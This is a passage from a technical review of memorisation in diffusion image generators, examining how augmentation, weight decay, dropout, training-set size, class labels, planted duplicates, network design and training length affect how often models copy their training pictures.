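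These experiments already take days to run. Gu and colleagues needed about 120 hours on eight GPUs to train on all of CIFAR-10, and their test never found a copy among that model's images. A typical run by Bonnaire and colleagues took about 50 hours on two GPUs for 2 million updates. At 300 updates per picture, a model trained on their largest set, 32,768 faces, should begin to copy after about 9.8 million updates, or some 250 hours. They stopped that run at 11 million, when the error on unseen faces was still close to the error on training faces. If flips double the number of updates needed, the same experiment would take about three weeks to reach the expected start of copying.

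Flips delay copying partly because the network trains on each exact version of an image half as often. But when Bonnaire and colleagues kept repetition equal across sets of 128 to 512 faces, the delay still grew in proportion to the number of faces. Flips should therefore postpone copying even if the network trains on each version as often as it would have trained on the original.

Some experiments also leave out augmentation because earlier ones did. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, uses the code of Bonnaire and colleagues, follows their set-up closely and applies no augmentation to its sets of 1,024 faces. Reusing a set-up makes results easier to compare, but it can also carry over a choice that was made for a different purpose.

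### Removing a possible explanation

Weight decay and dropout don't change the training pictures, so they cause no confusion about mirrored copies or the size of the training set. Researchers remove them because they might be what makes a network generalise. A diffusion model that learned the ideal denoiser would only copy its training pictures, so something must prevent it from learning that denoiser. If the model still produces new pictures without explicit regularisation, something else must be responsible.

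Zhang and colleagues made this kind of experiment well known with their work on classifiers. Besides the CIFAR-10 runs, they trained a larger network on the 1.28 million training pictures of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and switched the usual measures on and off:

| Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Accuracy on training pictures | Accuracy on unseen pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 92.18% | 77.84% |
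| on | off | off | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| off | off | on | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| off | off | off | 99.53% | 59.80% |

They list random crops and changes in brightness, saturation, hue and contrast as common augmentations, but not flips. They do not mention weight averaging.

With augmentation, dropout and weight decay all off, the network still named 59.80% of unseen pictures correctly, against 0.1% for guessing. Most of its ability to generalise must therefore have come from something else. Dropout and weight decay also failed to prevent memorisation. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true labels with random ones and left augmentation off, the network learned 95.20% of the random labels without dropout and weight decay, and 91.18% with both. They concluded that explicit regularisation, in which they include augmentation, is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for generalisation.

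The same held for other networks on CIFAR-10. AlexNet, an older design, classified 76.07% of unseen pictures correctly with neither weight decay nor random crops, 77.36% with weight decay, 79.66% with random crops and 81.22% with both. A simple network with three hidden layers scored 52.39% without weight decay and 53.35% with it. None of these runs used dropout.

Augmentation and regularisation can make a large difference even when they are not necessary for generalisation. Without them, accuracy on ImageNet dropped from 77.84% to 59.80%, and augmentation alone recovered 13 of those 18 percentage points. AlexNet with weight decay was also an exception in failing to learn the random labels. Other restraints remain when every explicit measure is switched off. The CIFAR-10 network that scored 85.75% without weight decay or crops still had batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside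 the network during training, and it scored 82.00% when that was removed. Zhang and colleagues also point to the training method, which in simple linear models picks out a solution with small weights from the many that fit the data perfectly.

Diffusion models can generate novel images without augmentation or weight decay. The CIFAR-10 run of Gu and colleagues used neither, and the early face generator of Bonnaire and colleagues used no augmentation. Neither model produced detectable copies. Dropout remains a possible explanation, because neither paper reports whether it was on. Marion and Wu sort the remaining explanations into three families: the network's limited capacity, the way training proceeds, and the network's design.

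### What stays on

A run without augmentation is not necessarily a run without regularisation. The papers' descriptions of their training give this picture:

| Experiment | Flips and random crops | Dropout | Weight decay | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | off | not stated | zero | on |
| Gu and colleagues, further training of Stable Diffusion | off | not stated | 0.000001 | on |
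| Pham and colleagues, CIFAR-10 and two sets of small greyscale pictures | flips off, crops not stated | 10% | not stated | on |
| Pham and colleagues, photographs of churches | flips off, crops not stated | none mentioned | not stated | on |
| Bonnaire and colleagues, faces | off | not stated | not stated | off |
| Marion and Wu, CIFAR-10 | not stated | not stated | not stated | on |

(Some of these researchers also cut the centre out of every photograph before training. That is not augmentation, because the network sees the same cut each time.)

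Weight averaging usually stays on. Dropout is the larger problem, because only Pham and colleagues report it. They removed flips to keep the size of the training set clear but kept 10% dropout in most of their models, which makes sense given their purpose. Their curves show how copying depends on the number of pictures in networks with dropout, but don't rule out that dropout itself affects copying.

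A setting that is "not stated" may still have been on, because training code often comes with settings that the paper never mentions. *Reducing Diffusion Model Memorization with Higher Order Langevin Dynamics* (2026) uses the same network design as Bonnaire and colleagues, also on faces, and gives a dropout rate of 10% for all its experiments. The list of settings that includes this rate does not mention flips, crops, weight decay or weight averaging. The shared design does not show that the two studies also used the same regularisation. None of the four papers in the table mentions gradient clipping, a common limit on how far one update can move the weights.

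Gu and colleagues set weight decay to zero because Ho and colleagues, Karras and colleagues and others had done so for ordinary diffusion models. Training without weight decay is often normal in this field. Leaving out flips and dropout departs further from usual practice, at least on CIFAR-10, where Ho and colleagues used both.

### Finding a cause or estimating a rate

Switching augmentation and regularisation off means that the results describe models few people would deploy. Whether this matters depends on the experiment's purpose.

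One legitimate reason is to find out what causes copying. The runs must then differ in only one factor, and the models must copy often enough for a difference to show. Gu and colleagues could learn little about causes from a model that never copied, so they moved to smaller training sets. If augmentation had cut copying to zero on those sets too, they would have had nothing to compare. A model that copies often is therefore more useful for this purpose, even if it is unrealistic.

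Another legitimate aim is to estimate how often a generator in use copies its training pictures. That requires augmentation, regularisation, a training set and a training length that match or are close to those of the real generator. The 92% measured on 1,000 unaugmented pictures does not estimate this rate, and Gu and colleagues do not claim that it does.

Even a well-isolated cause of copying may work differently once augmentation is back on. Weight decay in Zhang and colleagues' classifiers is a small example. In their main CIFAR-10 network, it raised test accuracy slightly without random crops and lowered it slightly with them, though differences this small may be chance. In AlexNet, it raised accuracy in both cases, by 1.29 points without crops and 1.56 with them. To find out whether a cause of copying also applies in ordinary training, researchers would have to test it both with and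 without augmentation.

The two aims are easiest to confuse in work on privacy. According to *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models*, earlier evaluations of membership tests commonly used diffusion models trained without flips. This is reasonable for comparing tests, but it is a poor way to estimate how much an ordinary model reveals about its training pictures, because flips may well reduce what the tests can detect.

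## What happens when only the data, the network or the labels change?

Gu and colleagues ran the widest set of one-factor experiments on copying, first released in 2023 and published in a journal in February 2025. They trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 for 40,000 epochs, ten times the usual length, and changed one property of the data, the network or the labels at a time. They used weight averaging but no augmentation or weight decay. The paper does not mention dropout.

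For each model, they reported the highest memorisation ratio reached during training. They ran most settings only once. In the two settings they repeated with three random seeds each, the ratio varied by less than 0.2 percentage points, so a gap of two or three points between settings is probably real.

### The largest set a model still copies

It is hard to compare models by their memorisation ratio at one set size, because almost every model copies when the set is very small and almost none does when it is large. Gu and colleagues therefore look for the size at which a model stops behaving like the ideal denoiser. They define *effective model memorisation* as the largest number of training pictures at which the expected memorisation ratio is still at least 90%. The definition only makes sense if the ratio falls as more pictures from the same source are added, and in their basic set-up it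 fell with each increase in set size.

To find this threshold, they train models on sets of increasing size, draw the curve of the ratio against size, and see where it crosses 90%. The basic model copied 92.09% of the time with 1,000 pictures and 60.93% with 2,000. A straight line between the two points crosses 90% at

1,000 + 1,000 × (92.09 − 90) / (92.09 − 60.93) ≈ 1,067 pictures.

Gu and colleagues set the level at 90%, but say that there is no principled way to choose it. At 50%, the same curve would give a threshold of about 2,400 pictures. They tried several levels for three of their comparisons and reached the same conclusions, although the thresholds changed. A model trained on more pictures than its threshold can still copy. With 5,000 pictures, nearly five times the 90% threshold, the basic model copied 9% of the time.

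### Smaller and more varied pictures

Shrinking the pictures raised the threshold a great deal. Gu and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10 and again with FFHQ, a collection of photographs of faces. The last column multiplies the threshold by the number of values in each picture:

| Collection | Resolution | Values per picture | Threshold | Values in the whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 1,000 | 3 million |
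| CIFAR-10 | 16 × 16 | 768 | just over 4,000 | 3 million |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 × 8 | 192 | about 8,000 | 1.5 million |
| FFHQ | 64 × 64 | 12,288 | 500 to 1,000 | 6 to 12 million |
| FFHQ | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | about 4,000 | 12 million |
| FFHQ | 16 × 16 | 768 | 8,000 to 10,000 | 6 to 8 million |

Within each collection, the values in the last column stay within a factor of about two while picture size changes sixteenfold. This suggests that the network could store a roughly fixed amount of pixel data, though six rough thresholds are weak evidence for a rule. At equal resolution, the threshold for faces was about four times that for CIFAR-10. Faces are more alike than CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, which may make them easier to store, but the face models also had an extra network level and trained on smaller batches.

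Variety within CIFAR-10 mattered much less. Gu and colleagues trained on pictures from one, two, five or all ten classes, keeping the total number the same, and found slightly less copying with more classes. With 1,000 pictures, the ratio was 94.59% for two classes and 92.32% for five, and the thresholds for five and ten classes were almost the same. In another test, they used only dogs and replaced a growing share of CIFAR-10's dogs with ImageNet dogs from 123 sub-classes, which also lowered the threshold slightly.

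An average over a whole set can hide large differences between single pictures. In experiments with CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) found that the copying of a training picture depended on how sparse the data were around it, and that this dependence weakened as the training set grew. Variety could therefore matter a lot for an isolated picture even though it hardly changes the ratio for the set. The CIFAR-10 pictures had no augmentation, and the description of the data does not cover dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

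### Width, depth and wiring

The network in these experiments is a U-Net, which processes the picture at lower and lower resolution and then works back up to full size. Its width is the number of channels, or parallel signals, at each stage, and its depth is the number of processing blocks at each resolution.

The threshold rose steadily as Gu and colleagues widened the network, from a little over 1,000 pictures at a width setting of 128 to about 5,000 at 320. When they deepened the network instead, the threshold rose from two blocks per resolution to six, then fell to between 1,000 and 2,000 pictures at twelve. In another series with a wider network, the ratio had several peaks as depth increased.

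The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to copying. The widest network had about 219 million parameters and the deepest about 138 million, but the widest network's threshold was at least two and a half times as high. Gu and colleagues note that training may fail in even deeper networks, so the deep networks may have had room to store more pictures than they did.

Small design details mattered as much as size. When two standard U-Net designs were trained on the same 1,000 pictures, DDPM++ copied them over 90% of the time and NCSN++ about 45%. One difference is that DDPM++ encodes the noise level with sine waves of fixed frequencies, while NCSN++ uses random frequencies. When Gu and colleagues gave DDPM++ random frequencies, it copied much less on both CIFAR-10 and faces, so this difference probably explains part of the gap.

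They also removed skip connections, which carry signals from the first half of a U-Net directly to the stage in the second half that works at the same resolution. The basic network has nine, three at each of its three resolutions. With only one left, the copying rate ranged from about 0% to over 90%, depending on which one it was. A single connection at the full 32 by 32 resolution was enough for DDPM++ to copy over 90% of the time. Removing one or two connections at any resolution made little difference, and the rate fell below 90% only when all three at full resolution were removed. A likely reason is that an exact copy needs fine detail, which is lost at lower resolutions.

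Copying fell more when the network was switched from DDPM++ to NCSN++ than when the training set was doubled. Two studies can therefore disagree about the effect of data or augmentation simply because they use different networks.

### Labels as addresses

Many generators receive a label along with each picture, such as "dog" or "ship", so that users can later ask for a dog or a ship. Labels made copying more common:

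| Training pictures | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 92.09% | 60.93% | 34.60% | 17.12% | 9.00% |
| True class labels | 96.59% | 79.46% | 55.62% | 37.59% | 23.00% |
| A different label for every picture | 100.00% | 99.88% | 99.89% | 99.57% | 99.66% |

Gu and colleagues found that copying depended on the number of labels. They had first supposed that the true labels increased copying because they carry information about the pictures, but the models copied about as much when the ten labels were assigned at random. FID was better with the true labels. With 5,000 pictures, about 10% of outputs were copies when all the pictures shared one label, and over 90% were copies when each picture got one of 1,000 labels at random. On 2,000 faces, copying rose from about 20% with one label to over 90% with 400.

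The most extreme test gave each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures its own label. The model trained on the same pictures without labels had never copied any of them, but with unique labels, over 65% of the outputs were copies within 12,000 epochs.

A label can let a denoiser reproduce a particular training picture even if the label doesn't describe that picture. Without labels, the ideal denoiser averages over the whole training set, but a label restricts the average to the pictures that share it. For example, we can label the values in the earlier one-pixel training set, giving 0 the label A and 1 the label B. At σ = 10, the denoiser returns about 0.5 without a label. With label B, it has only one value to average, so it returns 1 at every noise level and for every input. Any symbol would work as the label, provided that no other picture has it.

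In these experiments the random label is part of the input, so the network does not have to work out from a noisy picture which training picture lies underneath. In the classifier experiments the label was the required output, and the network could learn random labels only by memorising them.

A model trained with class labels behaves differently from a set of separate models, one for each class. Ten classes divide 5,000 pictures into groups of 500, and a model trained on 500 pictures alone should copy more than 90% of the time. The labelled model copied 23% of the time. All its classes share one network, which still has to store 5,000 pictures.

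If generation draws the labels evenly, the 65% ratio for 50,000 pictures implies that the network stored about 32,000 different pictures well enough for its outputs to pass as copies. So the lack of capacity that Gu and colleagues suggested can't be the only reason ordinary models don't copy that many. A network without labels also has to recognise which of the 50,000 pictures a noisy input came from, which is harder to learn. It may also need more training time. Marion and Wu conjecture that in most practical set-ups the move to memorisation would take longer than any reasonable training budget allows.

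### Equal epochs or equal updates?

Changing the size of a training set can also change how many times a model is trained on each picture, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Ma, Li and colleagues (2024) raise this objection in *An Inversion-based Measure of Memorization for Diffusion Models* to earlier studies of set size by Feng and colleagues, on an older type of generator, and by Somepalli and colleagues, on diffusion models. They argue that models with small training sets in those studies were probably trained on each picture more times.

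When researchers compare training sets of different sizes, they can keep either the number of epochs or the number of updates equal, and the choice makes a large difference. Gu and colleagues used batches of 512 pictures, so one epoch takes about 2 updates for 1,000 pictures and about 98 for 50,000.

| What is equal | Training pictures | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 1,000 | 40,000 | 78,125 |
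| Epochs | 50,000 | 40,000 | 3,906,250 |
| Updates | 1,000 | 40,000 | 78,125 |
| Updates | 50,000 | 800 | 78,125 |

No design can equalise both unless the batch grows with the set.

The objection does not apply to the result from Gu and colleagues, who kept epochs equal across their subsets. Their result on set size is stronger because the models trained on more pictures copied less even though they had more updates in which to start copying.

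The timing rule from the face experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, in which copying started after roughly 300 updates per training picture, probably doesn't fully explain this result. Training for equal epochs gives each picture the same number of updates, so if the rule were the whole explanation, all set sizes would start copying at about the same epoch, and the difference between 1,000 and 5,000 pictures should be modest after 40,000 epochs. Instead, the copying rate was 92% with 1,000 pictures and 9% with 5,000. The rule covers only the start of copying, which may spread more slowly in a larger set, but a limit on what the network can fit is the more natural explanation, because widening the network raised the threshold.

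*From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) trained five models on 100 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for 15,000 updates each, which meant 19,200 epochs for the smallest set and 38 for the largest. With up to 500 pictures, 52% to 100% of outputs were copies. With 2,000 pictures, only 4 of 50,000 samples were copies. Gu and colleagues measured 61% at that size, but they used a different network and trained for 40,000 epochs rather than 960. The settings listed for the five runs in *From Modes to Memories* do not mention flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

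Gu and colleagues' runs with different batch sizes suggest that the number of epochs matters more than the number of updates. Training for 40,000 epochs on 1,000 pictures takes 312,500 updates with a batch size of 128 and about 45,000 with a batch size of 896. The memorisation ratios were 89.52% and 92.77% respectively, so a sevenfold difference in updates changed little. However, Gu and colleagues scaled the learning rate with the batch size, so each update in the small-batch run was also smaller.

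Ma and colleagues separated the two factors with a different measure of memorisation. For a given picture, they search for a family of starting noises from which the model reliably reproduces it, then calculate how far that family departs from the random noise that generation normally starts from. A low score indicates strong memorisation, because a small departure means that ordinary use could easily produce the picture. From each of two face collections, CelebA-HQ and FFHQ, they took a small subset and one ten times larger. They trained models on these subsets for as many epochs as existing models had trained on the full collection, and used those existing models for the full collections. Their description of the training does not mention flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.

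Set size showed no strong relation to the score, whereas longer training clearly increased memorisation. The paper concludes that set size is not an independent determining factor, but its counts of copies don't fully support this. At the standard length of training, none of the models reproduced any training face in 10,000 samples, so there was no copying for set size to affect. At four times that length, the model trained on 250 CelebA-HQ faces reproduced 181 of them, and the one trained on 2,500 faces reproduced 3. These two models also trained for the same number of epochs. The fair conclusion is that repetition can produce an apparent effect of set size, and that a real effect appears once models train long enough to copy.

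### Planting duplicates

Some pictures may also appear more often than others within one training set. For the ideal denoiser, a picture that appears m times counts m times in the average. In the one-pixel example, generation from 0.3 at σ = 1 ended at 0. If the training set contains the value 1 eight times, the denoiser's first output is 0.87 instead of 0.45, and generation from the same start ends at 1. Duplicating a picture therefore widens the range of random starts that lead to it.

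López Amado and colleagues planted duplicates in CIFAR-10 to test this in a trained network. They repeated 64 pictures, eight at each of eight levels: 2, 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 appearances. With the rest of the 50,000 pictures, this made 62,616 training examples. They trained for 500,000 updates with 30% dropout and weight averaging but no flips, and they do not mention crops or weight decay. By the calibrated distance, 16,605 of 50,000 generated pictures were copies of the 64 repeated ones.

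Copies of the repeated pictures made up 33% of the output, although those pictures filled only 20% of the training set. Random draws from the training set would have produced about 10,100 such copies, so the model reproduced the duplicates more often than their share of the set would explain.

For comparison, the researchers used OpenAI's released model of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 without the planted duplicates. That model had an FID of 3.90, while the new model scored 26.46 on all its output and 4.70 when they left out the copies. So copying can worsen FID if the model repeats a few pictures so often that its output loses variety. The score without the copies shows that the model still made reasonable new pictures. The two models were not perfectly matched, since the new model's error on unseen pictures was 1% to 4.5% higher.

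Results from the released model also help interpret *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, the 2023 study in which Carlini and colleagues recovered training pictures from an OpenAI model. López Amado and colleagues report that the training pictures recovered by sampling from the released model belong to clusters of near-duplicates already in CIFAR-10. Many copies that seem to come from ordinary training may therefore result from accidental repetition in the dataset.

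To test how many times a picture must appear in the training data before the model memorises it, the researchers passed each picture through the denoiser repeatedly at a fixed noise setting and recorded the highest setting at which the picture stayed roughly the same. The median was 0.14 both for unseen pictures and for pictures that appeared once. For pictures that appeared eight or more times, it was between 1.04 and 1.43, so going from 8 to 800 appearances added little. The same pictures scored between 0.12 and 0.27 in the released model, which rules out the explanation that they were just easy to store.

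A second experiment gave a similar figure for generated copies. The researchers added pictures to a base of 10,000 from CIFAR-10, each between 1 and 32 times, and drew 100,000 samples. Copies began to turn up at about eight appearances, and every picture with 16 or more appeared in the output. The added pictures included coloured handwritten digits, which look unlike anything else in the set. The repeated-denoising test flagged 8 of 12 such digits that had appeared only once, although sampling never produced them. An unusual picture can thus be stored without being likely to come out. (The settings for this experiment do not mention augmentation, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging.)

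Ma and colleagues found the same sensitivity in faces. They repeated 250 faces in a set of 2,500 and trained the model for the standard length of time, at which it had reproduced none without repetition. It reproduced 65 of the 250 faces when they were repeated 5 times and 237 when they were repeated 10 times. In the larger FFHQ set, where they repeated 600 of 6,000 faces, the model reproduced 2 with 5 repetitions and 186 with 10.

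A model can copy the duplicated pictures in its training set and generalise on the rest. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space*, trained a model on CIFAR-10 after duplicating part of the set. The distribution of similarity between its output and the training pictures had two separate peaks, one for copies and one for new pictures. They do not say how often they repeated the duplicates, or whether they used flips, crops, dropout, weight decay or weight averaging. They measured similarity with SSCD, which Ma and colleagues found unreliable on pictures this small, so the existence of the two peaks is more reliable than their exact sizes.

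They also explain the split mathematically for a simple two-layer denoiser. From a group of different but related pictures, the network stores the main directions in which they vary, and it can use these to denoise new pictures of the same kind. A group of identical pictures has no variation, so the best use of the weights is to store the picture itself. The researchers prove that, for data in well-separated groups, there is a local optimum with both kinds of weights. They do not prove that training finds it, but they saw both kinds in a small trained network.

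Exact duplicates undo the effect of augmentation. Random flips halve how often each version of a photograph appears, and a second copy in the training set brings the original version back to one appearance per epoch. A picture that occurs 800 times would still appear about 400 times per epoch unflipped and 400 times mirrored. Even if random crops spread it over 50 versions, each would appear about 16 times. That is more than the roughly eight appearances at which López Amado and colleagues began to find copies, but they did not test duplicates with augmentation on, and the network may not store each version separately.

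## What do longer training and explicit regularisation do?

Gu and colleagues described each model by the highest memorisation ratio it reached, which does not show when copying began. Two groups independently followed models throughout training. Bonnaire and colleagues used faces, while Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025), in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10. Both found that a model first learns to make good new pictures and starts to copy only later, at a time proportional to the number of training pictures.

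### New pictures first, copies later

The two set-ups had little in common apart from the size of the pictures:

| | Bonnaire and colleagues | Favero and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures | greyscale faces, 32 × 32 | CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 |
| Training sets | 128 to 32,768 | 2,048 to 16,384 |
| Parameters | 1 to 16 million | about 500 million |
| Training method | gradient descent with momentum | Adam |
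| Batch size | 512, or the whole set if smaller | 128 |
| Updates | 2 million or more | 262,144 |
| Flips and crops | off | not stated |
| Dropout | not stated | 30% |
| Weight decay | not stated | not stated |
| Weight averaging | off | not stated |

In the main series of face experiments, which used a network of 4 million parameters, FID against unseen faces reached its lowest level after about 100,000 updates, whatever the size of the training set, and then stayed flat. Copying began at roughly 300 updates per training picture, so a model trained on 1,024 faces made its best pictures without copying for about 200,000 updates. A larger training set lengthens this period because copying starts later.

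Bonnaire and colleagues also varied the width of the network, W, from 16 to 64 channels. Wider networks produced good pictures sooner and also began copying sooner, with both times inversely proportional to W. Good pictures took about 3,000,000 / W updates. The 300 updates per picture was measured at W = 32, so with n training pictures, copying began after about 9,600 n / W updates. The ratio of the second time to the first is n / 313, which does not depend on the width. With fewer than about 300 faces, copying should therefore begin before the pictures reach their best quality, and changing the width would not help.

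Favero and colleagues generated 32,768 pictures at each check and used the distance-ratio test to identify copies. By the end of training, models trained on smaller sets copied up to 100% of the time, and the model trained on 16,384 pictures copied about 1% of the time. When they stopped training the 16,384-picture model at the start of copying, it had an FID of 5.4 and produced no copies. FID was best around this point and then worsened. Copying models had good FID scores in Gu and colleagues' experiments because the output was compared with the training set itself. Favero and colleagues compared it with all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10, and a model that reproduces 16,384 of them lacks the variety of the rest.

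In both studies, the denoising error on unseen pictures began to diverge from the error on training pictures before or around the time copies appeared. Favero and colleagues dated the start of copying to when this gap passed a fixed threshold. They found the same proportional delay in a diffusion model for text, trained on 64 to 1,024 passages from Wikipedia.

### Why a larger set delays copying

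Images of a single pixel show what the network has to learn. Suppose the training set is the eleven values 0, 0.1, ..., 1. When the noise is much weaker than the gaps between them, the ideal denoiser returns the nearest training value, so its graph is a staircase with eleven levels. The straight line y = x, which leaves the input unchanged, is never more than 0.05 away from this staircase. With only 0 and 1 in the training set, the staircase has a single large step, and the line differs from it by up to 0.5.

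A network that has learned the staircase can generate only training values, whereas the line also lets it generate any value between them. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions before jagged ones, so they learn something like the line first. Bonnaire and colleagues propose that this is why diffusion models generalise for a long time before they copy. With a larger training set, the steps that the network must still add are finer.

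Favero and colleagues explain the proportional delay more exactly. The training error is an average over P pictures, so the correction that the network must learn around any one picture counts for only 1/P of it. What all the pictures have in common counts in full, so the time needed to learn it does not depend on P. This also explains the earlier result that the delay remained when every update included the whole training set, since each picture still had only 1/P of the influence on each update.

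They prove a version of this for kernel regression, a simpler method whose training one can solve exactly. There, the error splits into components, and each component shrinks as exp(−λτ), where τ is the training time and λ is a number belonging to that component. For a component concentrated around one training picture, at a low noise strength σ,

λ ≈ C σ^ν / P,

where C and ν depend on the kernel. The time needed to learn these components is therefore at least proportional to P / σ^ν. If λ is 0.01 with 1,000 pictures, the error falls to 37% of its starting value in 100 units of time. With 8,000 pictures λ is 0.00125, and the same fall takes 800 units.

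Bonnaire and colleagues reach a similar result for a two-layer network whose first layer stays random. Its values of λ form two separate groups. The large ones do not depend on the size of the training set and produce the first stage of training. The small ones shrink as the set grows and produce the second stage. Both proofs are for models much simpler than a U-Net, so they make the mechanism plausible but do not establish it for real generators.

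A further experiment supports the idea that the early stage depends little on the particular pictures. Favero and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 faces and started generation from the same noise in both. The two models produced nearly identical faces until copying began, and after that each drifted towards its own training set. (The settings for this experiment list 30% dropout as well, and do not mention flips, crops, weight decay or weight averaging.)

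### From a small set to a large one

If the delay is proportional, cheap runs on small sets can predict expensive ones. Favero and colleagues fitted the law

start of copying = c × P^β

to CIFAR-10 sets of up to 2,048 pictures, and used it to predict the start for 16,384. The prediction was within 12% of the value they measured.

Going from 2,048 to 16,384 pictures multiplies the starting time by 8 if β = 1, and by 8.9, which is 11% more, if β = 1.05. An error of 12% over this range therefore corresponds to an error of about 0.05 in the exponent. Over a millionfold increase in the training set, the same error in the exponent would change the prediction by a factor of two. That is tolerable if the law still holds at that size, but nobody has checked whether it does.

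The constant c differs between set-ups. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the model trained on 16,384 pictures had begun to copy by update 262,144, so copying began after at most 16 updates per picture. With the faces, it began after about 300 updates per picture. The networks, training methods and batch sizes all differed, so a researcher who wants to use the law has to measure c for each set-up.

Stopping before copying starts also doesn't guarantee good output, because a training set can be so small that the model produces good output only after it starts copying. Favero and colleagues show this with strings from an artificial grammar, which lets them check whether each generated string obeys the rules. The grammar has 16 symbols, 4 alternatives for each rule and 3 levels of rules, and earlier work implies that a model needs about 16 × 4⁴ = 4,096 examples to learn it. With fewer examples, the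 models produced valid strings only once they had started copying. With 16,384 examples, more than 85% of the strings were valid well before any copying.

### Sweeps over data, size, batch and learning rate

Marion and Wu followed the same transition on CIFAR-10 while changing four settings in turn. They trained flow-matching models with class labels and weight averaging, and counted copies using SSCD features. They do not mention flips, crops, dropout or weight decay.

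| Setting increased | Range | Start of copying | Best fidelity before copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training pictures | 2,048 to 16,384 | later, in proportion | better |
| Parameters | 3 to 201 million | sooner | better |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | sooner, in proportion | worse |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | less speed-up than expected | better |

Copying also spread more slowly in larger training sets once it had begun, while the batch size hardly affected its spread.

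The first two rows are a problem for any theory in which only the ratio of network size to data matters. In such a theory, enlarging the network should have the same effect as shrinking the training set. The larger network did start copying sooner, as it would with a smaller training set, but it also produced better pictures, which shrinking the set did not achieve.

Marion and Wu's batch-size result conflicts with other work. They found that doubling the batch halved the number of updates before copying, so copying depended on the number of epochs. Favero and colleagues, in numerical tests of their theory, found that copying began after the same number of updates whether the batches were small or contained the whole set. If the number of epochs determined when copying began, the full-batch runs of Bonnaire and colleagues should have started copying after the same number of updates for every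 set size, but copying began later for larger sets. The explanation may be that chance differences between batches dominate each update when batches are as small as 16, so enlarging the batch makes updates more effective, but makes little difference beyond some size. Testing this would take runs of the same network with batches ranging from 16 pictures to the full set.

Marion and Wu also measured the distance between the generated and real pictures as groups. They used FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of both sets on to many lines and measures how far apart the sorted values lie. They had expected these distances to fall while the model generalised and to rise once it overfitted. Both distances were almost the same for training and unseen pictures.

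Unexpectedly, FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance both fell, rose and then fell again. Midway through training, the model had a low denoising error but produced pictures that were, as a group, far from real ones. Overfitting does not explain this, because it should affect the distance to unseen pictures differently from the distance to training pictures. Marion and Wu suspected that the network learned to remove strong and weak noise at different speeds, but they found no such pattern when they split the error by noise level, and the cause is still unknown. They see the same rise and fall in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curves for 1,024 faces, but did not see it in their own similar experiments on ImageNet.

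A worsening FID is therefore a poor signal for when to stop training, because it could come from the temporary rise rather than from copying. The gap in denoising error is a better guide.

### Does early stopping explain why large models rarely copy?

The start of copying is delayed in proportion to the number of training pictures, so Marion and Wu think that with a very large collection it would fall far beyond any training budget. At 300 updates per picture, a set of a billion pictures would need 300 billion updates, which would take more than 800 years at the speed of the face experiments. They argue that researchers should now study what the network learns before copying starts.

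The argument is convincing for a typical picture in a large set, but weaker for a repeated one. If a picture appears m times, its share of the training error is m/P instead of 1/P, so the reasoning of Favero and colleagues implies that the network should learn it about m times sooner. A picture that appears 16 times among 50,000 should be copied about as early as a single picture in a set of 3,125. This fits the result of López Amado and colleagues, who planted duplicates and found that the model copied the repeated pictures while still making new ones. Some pictures can therefore be at risk of being copied even if training ends long before copying starts on average.

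Limited capacity is the main rival explanation. Bonnaire and colleagues expect that, for any given network, some training sets are too large to copy however long it trains. They did not find that size. When they trained three and eight times longer than it took to produce good pictures, the largest set the network copied kept growing, with no visible limit. In their simplified two-layer network, the limit comes when the number of training examples equals the number of units in the hidden layer.

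The best-known model that did not copy may have been too small to copy its training set, or it may not have trained for long enough. Gu and colleagues trained it on all of CIFAR-10 for 12,000 epochs, or about 1.2 million updates, and found no copies. At 16 updates per picture, the network of Favero and colleagues should start copying the same set by update 800,000. However, that network has about nine times as many parameters as the 56 million of Gu and colleagues, which makes it about three times as wide, because parameters grow roughly with the square of the width. If the number of updates before copying starts is inversely proportional to width, as it was for the faces, the smaller network would start only after about 2.4 million updates, twice as many as it received. A run several times longer could distinguish the two explanations, because a network limited only by training time would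 eventually start to copy.

Stopping time also cannot explain how much a model eventually copies. In the face experiments, the final share of copies varied with the size of the training set, and in Marion and Wu's experiments, copying spread more slowly in larger sets. A full explanation probably needs to include training time, model capacity and network design, the last of which Marion and Wu kept fixed.

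### Weight decay, weight averaging and dropout

Explicit regularisation is the more familiar remedy for overfitting, and Gu and colleagues tested weight decay directly. They used CIFAR-10 and their usual settings (weight averaging on, augmentation off, dropout not stated), and again measured FID against the training set:

| Weight decay | Copies, 1,000 pictures | FID | Copies, 2,000 pictures | FID |
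|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.09% | 7.99 | 60.93% | 14.41 |
| 0.00001 | 91.67% | 8.17 | 61.63% | 15.73 |
| 0.0001 | 92.47% | 8.08 | 61.03% | 14.36 |
| 0.001 | 92.11% | 9.37 | 58.39% | 12.75 |
| 0.01 | 89.07% | 13.47 | 35.88% | 17.02 |
| 0.05 | 13.79% | 41.08 | 0.03% | 51.70 |
| 0.1 | 1.33% | 63.78 | 0.00% | 48.21 |

Weak weight decay had almost no effect. A weight decay of 0.05 nearly eliminated copying, but it also raised FID (higher is worse) from 14.41 to 51.70 on the larger set. A model that generated only noise would also copy nothing, so the low copying ratio alone does not show that weight decay made the model generalise.

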